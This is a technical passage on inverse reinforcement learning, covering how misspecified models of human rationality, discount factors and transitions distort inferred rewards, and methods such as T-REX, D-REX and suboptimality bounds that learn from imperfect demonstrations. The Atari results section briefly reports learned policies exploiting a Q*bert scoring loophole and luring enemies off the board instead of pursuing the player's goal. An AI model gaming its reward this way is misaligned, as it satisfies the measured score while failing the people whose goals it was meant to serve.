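Real people do not fit a learner's behavioural model as closely as the expert in those mazes did. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) cites a finding by Orsini and colleagues that human demonstrations differ detectably from data generated with the standard models. The behavioural model that a learner assumes will therefore almost certainly differ somewhat from how the person acts, a mismatch called misspecification. The size of the resulting error in the inferred reward depends on which part of the model is wrong.

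### Three models of a choice

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume one of three behavioural models. As before, Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

- Optimality: in each state s, the person takes only actions with the highest Q*(s,a).
- Boltzmann rationality: π(a|s) ∝ exp(α Q*(s,a)), where α is the rationality parameter.
- Maximal causal entropy: the person's policy maximises E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + (1/α) H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ], where H is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely.

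The choice of model determines what an observer concludes from an apparent mistake. Suppose the depot manager replaces the engine nine times in ten at mileage 3 and otherwise keeps it. The observer knows the maintenance costs but not the price of an engine. An observer who assumes the manager acts optimally cannot treat the exceptions as errors, so keeping and replacing the engine must be equally good at that mileage, and the price must be exactly 5.61. The observer would reach the same conclusion from one exception in a thousand.

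An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality uses the frequency of the exceptions to measure how much worse it is to keep the engine. If α is 10, odds of nine to one mean that replacing is better by (ln 9)/10, or about 0.22, which puts the price at about 5.0, its true value. But the estimate depends on the α that the observer assumes. The same record gives 4.4 for an α of 5, and 5.3 for an α of 20.

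Under maximal causal entropy, the person gets a bonus for keeping their choices random, so occasional exceptions are part of the best policy and not mistakes. This changes the inference most when an action leads to further choices. Ziebart and colleagues described three paths from A to B, where the first junction offers either a direct path or a road that later splits in two. If a driver takes the direct path on half of all trips and α is 1, a Boltzmann observer concludes that the direct path is as good as the best path beyond the other turn. An observer who assumes maximal causal entropy expects three equally good paths to get a third of the trips each, and so concludes that the direct path is better by ln 2, or about 0.69. If it were better by only 0.1, this model would still put 64 per cent of the trips on the other road. A person who maximises causal entropy can therefore take the worse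 action more often than the better one, which a Boltzmann-rational person never does.

### Which errors are harmless

To find out which errors matter, Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Call the learner's model f and the person's real way of acting g. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward function R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward. They call f robust to misspecification with g when four conditions hold:

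1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. This guarantees that the learner's answer is equivalent to the truth.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the learner would also succeed if its model were right.
3. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too, so the learner never meets behaviour that is impossible under its model.
4. f and g are different.

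"Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The stricter sense matters when a robot cannot carry out the best policy and has to choose among worse ones. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive rescaling and redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

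Their results for the three models assume finitely many states and actions, and no restriction on what the reward function might be:

| Learner's model | Harmless errors if only the optimal policies must match | Harmless errors if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong α only |
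| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong α only |

The optimality model fails the second condition even when it is correctly specified, because many reward functions share an optimal policy but rank the other policies differently. One version of the model, in which the person is known to use every optimal action, meets the condition for optimal policies but is not robust to any error.

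In the middle row, a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise still finds the right optimal policies when the person errs at a constant rate regardless of the stakes, because the best action is still the most frequent. The learner fails when the errors are systematic. For example, if an engine costs 8 and the manager always replaces it at mileage 3 out of habit, she never takes the best action at that mileage, which is to keep the engine.

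A wrong α is also harmless only if the learner is free to choose any reward function, because it can then compensate for the error by rescaling its rewards. The depot's observer cannot do this because the maintenance costs are already known, so the inferred price moved from 4.4 to 5.3 as the assumed α changed.

### Small errors in behaviour

Two reward functions are either equivalent or not, so these results do not distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced equivalence with a distance between two reward functions, which is 0 if they rank all policies alike, 1 if they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A model is ε-robust to g if it meets the four conditions with "at a distance of at most ε" in place of "equivalent".

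Their main theorem applies to models in which reward functions that produce the same behaviour also rank policies the same way, as with Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy. Such a model f is ε-robust to a different g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some transformation t that changes each reward function by at most ε. In other words, the person must behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with slightly different preferences. The theorem does not cover the optimality model, which is not ε-robust to any g when ε is below some threshold, in any problem with more than one state or more than two actions.

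The learner can infer the wrong preference even when the person's behaviour is close to what the model predicts. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with an α of 1 faces two options and finds the first better by 0.02. They choose it 50.5 per cent of the time, while someone with exactly the opposite preference chooses it 49.5 per cent of the time. A deviation of one percentage point can therefore reverse the learner's conclusion.

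Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general. Their theorem assumes that small changes in the reward produce small changes in the modelled behaviour, that the candidates include every reward function of some fixed size, and that policies with nearly equal action probabilities count as close. Under these conditions, no limit on how far the person may depart from the model, however strict, guarantees a distance below 1 between the inferred and true reward functions. Ruling out tiny rewards does not help, because a large reward function can consist mostly of potential shaping, which has no effect on behaviour, plus a tiny preference.

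This result is less serious than it sounds, because the distance ignores how much a person cares which option they get. The person in the troublesome example hardly cares, and loses 0.02 if the learner gets their preference backwards. If the goal is to avoid large losses, it is more relevant to measure the loss in absolute terms, as Villin and colleagues do in their bound for experts who depart from the model.

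### A wrong discount factor

Errors about how the demonstrator discounts the future are harder to excuse. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.5 can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 in two steps. The later reward is worth 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 to them now, so they take the 1. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour and a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the later reward, x, satisfies 0.81x ≤ 1, and so is at most about 1.23. It attributes to a low reward a choice that was due to impatience. If it later chooses for the demonstrator between x and a reward of 2, both available immediately, it will pick the 2, even though x is actually 3.

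Allowing for noise does not fix this problem. Suppose the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the learner knows α. From many repetitions of the choice, the learner can infer that the later option is worse by 0.25. It then solves 0.81x = 0.75 and gets x ≈ 0.93, a precise estimate that is less than a third of the true value.

A discount factor of 0.5 is an extreme case, but the effect of even a small error grows with the delay. If the true factor is 0.89 and the learner assumes 0.9, it will underestimate the value of a reward two steps away by about 2 per cent. For a reward a hundred steps away, its estimate will be about a third of the true value.

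In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that a learner with the wrong discount factor cannot be sure of finding the right optimal policies, but they presumed that a nearly correct factor would give nearly correct preferences. Their 2024 theorem shows that this does not hold in general. If the assumed and true discount factors differ at all, the distance between the learned and true reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which is the distance between unrelated reward functions. The theorem applies to any behavioural model whose predictions do not change under potential shaping, including all three standard ones, and to any environment where at least one choice of action affects what happens next.

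Skalse and Abate explain the reason with a trip from a start to a goal, either directly or through a stop. Suppose 90 is added to the reward for reaching the stop and 100 is subtracted from the reward for going on from there. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss is worth exactly 90 at the start, so the two changes cancel and a learner who assumes 0.9 cannot tell whether they are part of the person's reward function. At 0.89, the loss is worth only 89, so the changes make the detour better by 1. With changes of 9,000 and 10,000 instead, the detour becomes better by 100. The amounts can be arbitrarily large, so any difference between the discount factors can outweigh everything else the person cares about.

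A wrong belief about the environment causes the same problem. Suppose a person walks on a grid of slippery squares, where each step takes them straight ahead or diagonally forward to either side, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any move with a rightward component and −1 for any with a leftward component. Another gives −1 for a move straight to the right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. On the slippery grid, both give an average of 1 for setting off to the right, and nobody can tell them apart by watching the person. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left. The theorem for transition probabilities has the same form as the one for discounting. If the learner's model is insensitive to redistribution, as the three standard models are, and its transition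 probabilities are wrong for even one action in one state, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

These worst-case results show that a badly wrong reward function fits the data, but not whether a given algorithm would choose it. If there is good reason to believe that rewards are simple or rare, a learner restricted to such rewards may avoid the bad cases. In the extreme case where the person gets a reward for only one particular transition, assuming the wrong discount factor does not change which policies are optimal. But restricting the learner this way requires knowing that the true reward belongs to the restricted set. Skalse and Abate note that people who use these methods choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and studies of how people discount the future produce a wide range of estimates.

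### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour alone is not enough to infer a person's behavioural model along with their reward function, which would otherwise be a natural way to avoid the damage done by a wrong model. They describe a person as a pair (p,R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because some planner returns π whatever the reward.

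The manager who always replaces the engine at mileage 3 is compatible with all of these:

| How she plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Optimally | Low costs, with an engine price between 2.9 and 5.61 |
| Optimally, then acts one step early | Low costs, with an engine price between 5.61 and about 9.05 |
| Replaces at mileage 3 whatever she wants | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does |
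| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid doing exactly what she does |
| Chooses the worst plan available | High costs |

Each row predicts every action she will take in this depot. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows her policy perfectly from the start, so more data cannot help. Adding more environments cannot help either, although it did reduce the ambiguity about the commuter's road preferences. That method relied on a known planner, and a planner of unknown type could do something different in each new environment.

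Christiano had made much the same point informally. Armstrong and Mindermann also answered the objection that the learner should prefer the simplest explanation. In their argument, a pair's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

1. A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only one more short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, and it will output the policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
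2. A program that outputs the policy needs only a short addition to output a degenerate pair, such as a zero reward with a planner that always returns this policy.
3. So the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

The same reasoning applies to the last row of the table. If (p, R) is compatible, so is the pair with reward −R and a planner that minimises where p maximises. Reversing both takes very little extra code, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from their opposite.

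The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer happens to have the shortest code. It is a conjecture that the pair we would recognise as correct is much more complex than the degenerate ones. The evidence is that human irrationality is full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. Slovic and Tversky asked subjects about a well-known puzzle in choosing between gambles and got different answers, and some subjects changed their minds after hearing an argument. The conjecture seems plausible, but the main conclusion does not depend on it, because a learner that cannot tell a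 goal from its opposite already has a serious problem.

Nobody who watched the manager would seriously think she was trying to waste money. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation cannot supply these beliefs. The theorem is a reason for anyone building a learning system to choose such assumptions deliberately and write them down, but it does not show that the assumptions have to be strong.

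### Learning the bias from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests experimentally how weak the assumptions about the demonstrator can be. It begins with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. A learner that treats mistakes as random noise cannot distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. A learner that attributes the delay to a preference for short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

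Shah and colleagues first assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This rules out planners that behave arbitrarily from one task to the next, but not someone who consistently pursues the opposite of their goals. They therefore need a second assumption, and they tried two. In one version, the learner is given the demonstrator's reward function for some tasks. It trains a neural network to reproduce the demonstrator's planning on those tasks, then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain behaviour on the others. In the other version, the learner is given no rewards, and the demonstrator is assumed to be close to optimal. The algorithm learns the planner and the rewards together while keeping the planner near optimal.

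The experiments used simulated demonstrators on a grid with good and bad locations. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation on the way to a larger reward, and some were too confident or too cautious about the chance of slipping. Using a neural network to learn the demonstrator's planner produced better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the errors this introduced were much larger than the benefit. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better overall, even when the method that learned the planner was given some of the true rewards.

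The impossibility result did not stop this approach, but the quality of the network limited it in practice. Shah and colleagues expected the network to improve as research on such planners advanced. The assumptions may be a more lasting problem. The researchers admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they use rules of thumb specific to each. A planner learned from one kind of task would then mislead the learner about another.

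### Modelling a known bias

The alternative is to put a specific bias into the model by hand, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did in work published in 2016. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, that work used Bayesian inference to identify biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting along with the person's preferences. Evans and his colleagues also showed that random noise is a poor substitute, because a learner that expects independent mistakes takes a repeated suboptimal action as strong evidence of a preference.

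Hyperbolic discounting is a good example because it produces a distinctive pattern of choices. Many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but on the thirtieth day they take the 100 dollars. Someone with a constant discount factor who chooses without noise and values the money the same on both days cannot reverse their preference this way, because both choices compare the same two sums a day apart. Under a simple hyperbolic model, a reward r at a delay of d days is worth r/(1 + kd). The 110 dollars is always worth more from a month away, but the 100 dollars is worth more on the day if k is more than 0.1. The reversal is therefore evidence that k is more than 0.1. A learner that assumes constant discounting and allows only for noise would have to treat one of the two choices as a mistake.

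This works because the learner starts from a short list of possible planners that includes hyperbolic discounters. No planner on the list pursues the opposite of its goals, so the sign of the reward is not in doubt. If the person's real bias is missing from the list, the learner will attribute its effects to the listed biases or to the reward. It is also unclear how accurate the parameters have to be. Skalse and Abate leave open whether hyperbolic models have the same extreme sensitivity as models with a constant discount factor.

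### When mistakes are informative

A bias can even be an advantage if the learner models it correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates a range of biases by altering one part at a time of the Bellman equation, which defines optimal value. Replacing the maximum with a weighted average gives Boltzmann noise. Distorting the transition probabilities gives optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control. Lowering the discount factor or stopping the calculation after a few steps gives short-sightedness. Changing the reward values gives loss aversion.

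They then tested how well a learner with the correct model could infer the reward. The problems had 10 states and 2 actions with random transitions, and the learner had to find the true reward function among 64 candidates after watching 3, 15 or 30 steps. They scored it by log loss, which is low when the learner gives the true candidate a high probability. With enough data, the learner did better with a biased demonstrator than with a perfectly rational one for at least one setting of every bias except loss aversion. At 30 steps, a strong form of optimism was the most informative.

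The same thing happened in the depot. The choices of a manager who never errs are consistent with a wide range of prices, but if she keeps the engine one time in ten, an observer who knows her α can infer the price. In Chan and colleagues' driving example, a driver who plans far ahead merges and stays in lane whether or not they like high speeds, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to pass on the right, which reveals the preference.

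The benefit disappears if the model is wrong. When the learner treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its answers could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior beliefs. This can happen because a learner with the wrong model grows confident in a wrong answer, which log loss penalises heavily. However, Chan and colleagues found evidence that a learner that assumed the right type of bias, but with inaccurate parameters, still did better than one that assumed noise. This finding is more hopeful than Skalse and Abate's theorems but compatible with them, because the theorems concern the worst reward function that anyone could construct, while the simulations average over a modest set of candidates.

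These demonstrators were all simulated, and each had a single bias that the experimenters chose. Chan and colleagues explain that they had little choice, since real people have several biases at once and nobody has independent access to their true reward functions. The experiments therefore give a good reason to model biases, but little guidance on how to find out which ones a particular person has.

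### Checks before trusting an inferred reward

The most common check is to hold back some of the demonstrations and see whether the fitted model predicts them. This will expose a model that describes behaviour badly, but it cannot distinguish between the rows of the manager's table, which all predict her behaviour perfectly. It can also miss a wrong discount factor. For example, the earlier demonstrator, who has a factor of 0.5 and values the later reward at 3, chooses it over a reward of 1 if the wait is only one step. A learner who assumes a factor of 0.9 concludes from this choice that the later reward is worth at least 1.11, which narrows the range to between 1.11 and 1.23. Any value in that range correctly predicts the choice between these two rewards at every possible delay, yet is less than half the true value.

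Another check is to refit the reward under different assumptions about the person's rationality and see whether the recommendation changes. In the depot, assumed values of α from 5 to 20 give prices from 4.4 to 5.3, but replacing at mileage 3 is always the best policy, so an error in α within this range would not change the recommendation. The data can also rule out some values of α. A manager with an α of 5 and a price of 4.4 would replace about 6 per cent of engines that reach mileage 2, whereas one with an α of 10 and a price of 5 would almost never do so.

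But varying only α can give false reassurance. When the learner is free to choose any reward function, a wrong α is harmless, so the recommendation will pass this test even if the model is badly wrong in other ways. Varying the discount factor, the assumed transitions and the type of bias is more useful. In the example with the delayed reward, the upper limit on x is 4 with an assumed discount factor of 0.5, 2.04 with 0.7 and 1.23 with 0.9, which is a clear warning. The check still covers only the errors someone thought to include; varying α and γ, for example, would not reveal that the manager acts one step early out of habit.

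The most direct check is to find a case where the remaining explanations predict different choices, and ask the person about it. For the delayed reward, the learner can offer x and a reward of 2 at the same moment, so discounting doesn't affect the choice. The demonstrator takes x, which rules out every value up to 1.23. In the depot, the observer can ask to see the invoice for the last engine. Villin and colleagues' method for choosing environments automates part of this, but it looks for uncertainty about the reward and assumes the expert's way of planning is known.

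The answer to such a question settles only the point being asked about, so somebody has to suspect the discount factor before they think of removing the delay. The person's bias may also affect the answer. If the manager is asked in the abstract when she would replace an engine that costs 8, she may well say "at mileage 3" because that is when she has always done it.

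## Using demonstrations that are imperfect

Modelling a person's mistakes requires knowing what kind of mistakes they make. If people can do a task but do it badly, another option is to find out how good each demonstration was. Someone may be able to rank the demonstrations, give an upper limit on how far each falls short of the best possible performance, or say which ones failed.

### Ranked demonstrations

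Standard methods look for a reward function that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, looked for one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their method, trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), fits a neural network that gives each state a reward. If R_i is the sum of these rewards along demonstration i, the model's probability that demonstration j is better than demonstration i is

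P(j better than i) = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)).

Training raises this probability for every pair in which j ranks higher. A reinforcement learning program then searches for the behaviour with the highest learned reward. Under the standard approach, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration. Here it gives every pair a probability of one half, so even one ranked pair is evidence against it.

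The method needs only the states, not the demonstrator's actions, and it fits the reward without having to solve a decision problem. To get enough training data from about a dozen demonstrations, Brown and colleagues compared thousands of short clips and assumed that the clip from the better demonstration was the better clip. This assumption is sometimes false, but the errors tend to average out.

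A learner that follows the trend in a ranking past the best demonstration can do better or worse than that demonstration. Suppose a behaviour is described by one number between 0 and 5, and the demonstrations are at 1, 2 and 3, with higher numbers ranked better. If the learned reward is a multiple of this number, the multiple must be positive, so the learner chooses 5. If the number is a runner's speed in a race, 5 is the right choice and much better than any of the demonstrations. If it is the number of teaspoons of salt in a pot of soup, and the soup is best at 3.5, the true reward might be −(x − 3.5)². The demonstrations are then worth −6.25, −2.25 and −0.25, which gives the same ranking, but five teaspoons are worth −2.25, which is worse than the best demonstration.

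A more flexible reward function does not solve this problem. Among rewards of the form −(x − c)², any c above 2.5 fits the ranking, so the belief that more is better has to come from another source. The runner's coach already knows that more speed is better, but the cook does not know this about salt. Brown and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner can be guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator if it knows which features are good and which are bad.

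### Making a ranking by adding noise

Ranking demonstrations is tedious, and old recordings often have no ranking. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX), which generates a ranking automatically in four steps.

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
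2. Run the copy many times at several noise levels, where a noise level of ε means that it takes a random action with probability ε.
3. Rank the runs by noise level, with the noisiest at the bottom.
4. Fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX, and train a new policy on it.

When D-REX adds noise to its copy of the demonstrator, it treats whatever becomes rarer as probably good and whatever becomes more common as probably bad. This assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes the copy worse. In the two simulated robots and seven Atari games that Brown and colleagues tested, performance fell almost steadily as they added noise.

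The learner can still go in the wrong direction when the assumption holds. Suppose the cook always uses 2 teaspoons of salt, and a random action is any amount between 0 and 5 with equal probability. The cook's soup is worth −2.25 and a random one about −3.08 on average, so noise makes the soup worse. But noise also raises the average amount of salt, from 2 towards 2.5. A learner whose reward is a multiple of the amount therefore learns that less salt is better and makes soup with none, which is worth −12.25.

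Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which the learner is certain to beat the demonstrator:

best possible return − demonstrator's return > e_Φ + 2e/(1 − γ).

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and e_Φ is the largest difference between the feature expectations of the learned policy and those of the best policy. The demonstrator has to be bad enough that the learner can do better despite its errors. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the learned reward is off by as much as 0.1 in some state, the guarantee applies only to demonstrators whose return is more than 20 below that of the best policy. Nobody can check this condition without knowing the true reward, but it explains why these methods look most impressive with poor demonstrators.

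### Results in games and simulated robots

Both methods usually beat the best demonstration in Atari games. The scores below come from the best of three training runs, so they are somewhat higher than a typical run would give. The two tests also used different demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
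| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX also outperformed its demonstrations at every quality level tested on two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, but did worse than them at one level on a third, Ant. D-REX scored 2,072 on Hopper, where the best demonstration scored 1,168, and 973 on HalfCheetah, where the best scored 188. The robots' goal was to move forward as fast as possible, so these tasks are more like the race than the soup.

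T-REX failed in Pong, where its learned reward favored long games with no clear winner. In Q*bert, its learned reward predicted scores poorly, but the policy could score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. D-REX exploited a known Q*bert loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Both methods succeeded in Q*bert by the game's own score, but this is weak evidence that either had inferred the player's goal.

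Most of the demonstrations came from partly trained programs, but Brown and colleagues also tried T-REX on recordings of novice human players in five games, ranked by their true scores. It beat the best human recording in three of them, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman. When crowd workers ranked the programs' demonstrations from video, they got between 63 and 88 per cent of the pairs right, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. It worked on most of the robot tasks even when attempts were ranked only by the order in which a learning program had produced them.

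Later researchers have tried to relax these requirements. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks, and that a policy trained on a fixed reward can reach states that no demonstration covered. Its method infers differing levels of expertise from a mixed set of demonstrations, without a ranking. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 method by Sikchi and colleagues that learns the reward and the policy together. It adds that a ranking may not exist if people are equally good overall but specialise in different parts of a task.

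### A limit on how bad each demonstrator is

Kim and colleagues replace the ranking with a declared bound ε_k on each demonstrator's suboptimality gap. A reward function is feasible if, under it, no demonstrator's gap exceeds their bound. No demonstrator has to be optimal, and the learner does not need a model of how people err.

Suppose one depot manager always replaces engines at mileage 2 and another waits until mileage 4. As before, only the price of an engine is unknown. Someone vouches that, starting from a new engine, the early replacer's total discounted cost is at most 4 above the lowest possible, and the late replacer's at most 1. The early replacer would exceed this bound if the price were above 5.19, and the late replacer would if it were below 4.46. So the price lies between 4.46 and 5.19, and throughout that range the best policy is to replace at mileage 3, which neither manager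 does.

In larger problems, let d_k(s,a) be the discounted share of time that demonstrator k spends taking action a in state s. Their average reward is the sum of r(s,a)d_k(s,a), which is linear in r. To compare it with the best possible average, the method uses any function v that satisfies v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a)v(s′) for every state and action, since such a v can never be below the optimal value. A reward function is feasible exactly when some such v also satisfies

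(1 − γ) Σ μ(s)v(s) − Σ r(s,a)d_k(s,a) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k,

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s. Each demonstrator adds one linear inequality, and a linear programme can search the intersection. To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1.

A new demonstrator can only shrink the set of candidate reward functions, and does so exactly when some reward function still in the set would give them a gap above their declared bound. Kim and colleagues also offer a simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary. The set shrinks if the newcomer's bound is below α/Z, where Z is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the newcomer spends outside them. A reward of 1/Z on every visited pair and zero elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, so it is always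 in the set before the newcomer arrives, and it gives the newcomer a gap of α/Z. For example, if earlier drivers used only routes A and B, and a new driver takes route C on 60 per cent of trips, this reward gives the new driver a gap of 0.3, so any declared bound below 0.3 removes it from the set.

### When the bounds recover the right reward

Kim and colleagues measure success by the furthest that the truly best behaviour falls short of optimal under any remaining reward function. If this gap is zero, the truly best behaviour is optimal under every remaining reward function. They prove two limits on the gap, both assuming that the declared bounds are true.

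One limit on the worst gap depends on how close the demonstrators come to the best behaviour. For any weighting of the demonstrators, the worst gap is at most the total difference between their weighted average state-action shares and those of the best behaviour, plus the average of their declared bounds under the same weights. A driver who takes the best route on 95 per cent of trips and a different route on the other 5 per cent differs from the best behaviour by 0.1 in total. If the driver's declared bound is 0.02, the worst gap is at most 0.12.

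The other theorem does not need any demonstrator to be near the optimum. In the depot example, the truly best policy is to replace at mileage 3. If the price were 7, waiting until mileage 4 would beat that policy by 1.2, and that policy would still beat the early replacer by 7.2. The early replacer would then fall 8.4 short of the best, more than twice the declared bound of 4, so the price cannot be 7. More generally, a reward function may wrongly rank some other behaviour above the truly best one by more than δ. In essence, the theorem requires that under this reward the truly best behaviour still beats some demonstrator by more than ε_k − δ. That demonstrator then falls more than ε_k short of the best, which makes the wrong reward infeasible. If there is such a demonstrator for every wrong reward of this kind, the worst gap is at most δ.

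A finite number of demonstrators can be enough, but the condition for this depends on the best behaviour, which is unknown, so nobody can check it in advance.

The bounds are also limited because they imply only that what people did was not too bad, never that anything else was worse. A reward that is the same everywhere therefore always satisfies them. In the depot, the known maintenance costs ruled out such a reward. Elsewhere, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators' average behaviour over a baseline policy that they know or assume to be much worse.

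### Where other estimators stay wrong

Kim and colleagues proved that two standard alternatives can have a large constant error even when the limit based on closeness to the best behaviour is arbitrarily small.

The example for maximum entropy has two actions. One good demonstrator nearly always takes the right action, and many bad ones always take the wrong action. The bad ones have a declared bound of 1, which no reward function can exceed, so they have no effect on the feasible set. The maximum-entropy estimator uses a low rationality parameter for them but still counts their choices, so enough of them will outweigh the good demonstrator. With parameters of 10 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the bad ones, 27 bad demonstrators are enough for the estimated reward to favor the wrong action by at least 0.5, out of a maximum of 1.

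The example for rankings is less convincing. It has one optimal demonstrator, two mediocre ones who nearly always take a second-rate action, and one bad one. The ranking places the other three above the bad one but does not compare the optimal demonstrator with the mediocre ones. The estimator then puts all its reward on the second-rate action. Adding the two missing comparisons makes the same estimator put all its reward on the best action. The example therefore shows that an incomplete ranking can mislead the estimator, but not that ranking itself is flawed.

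### Experiments with weak demonstrators

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with one goal and 20 portals that lead from one square to another. Each simulated demonstrator knew the right action at some portal entrances and otherwise planned as if there were no portals. Each provided 100 recordings of 40 steps. The results are averages over 20 random maps and show the gap that the inferred reward assigned to the truly best behaviour, so zero is ideal.

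| What each demonstrator knows | Bounds, 1 demonstrator | Bounds, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| A single, different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the top row, the twentieth demonstrator knows every portal and is optimal. In the bottom row, the bounds still bring the gap down to 0.043, even though every demonstrator is poor. Kim and colleagues left the ranking method out of the comparison because it did worse than both and requires an ordering that this setting doesn't provide.

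They also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each answer chained together one to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide or take powers. Each of five artificial demonstrators could use only one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The test was whether the trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. With the bounds, it did so 63.7 per cent of the time after training on one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3 per cent, worse than guessing.

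Some of this advantage may come from the baseline. The bad baseline answers also had "unknown" in place of every tool, so the learner could identify the demonstrators' characteristic mistake by comparison with the baseline, which the maximum-entropy method could not do. Real demonstrators' errors rarely match an example of bad behaviour so exactly.

### Where the bounds come from

A declared bound is a statement about the true reward, which the learner is trying to find. Sometimes there is outside evidence for the bound. For example, a depot's accounts may show roughly how much more its manager spends than the managers of the best-run depots. It is much harder to say what a gap of 0.1 means for a person folding laundry, on a scale where the rewards of all possible state-action pairs add up to 1.

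Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown. They suggest starting with loose bounds and gradually tightening them while monitoring the method's performance on held-out data and how badly it violates the constraints. But measuring performance requires knowing what good performance is. Their experiments gave every demonstrator the same bound of 0.1, so the results do not show how the method performs when the bounds are wrong.

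A bound that is too small can exclude the truth, while one that is too large is safe but uninformative. At the true engine price of 5, the late replacer wastes 0.53. If someone sets the late replacer's bound at 0.3, the price must be at least 5.26, but the early replacer's bound of 4 requires it to be at most 5.19. No price satisfies both, so the observer can tell that something is wrong. If the early replacer's bound is instead a more cautious 6 and someone declares the late replacer optimal, the observer infers a price between 5.61 and 6.09 and recommends replacing at mileage 4, with no sign of an error.

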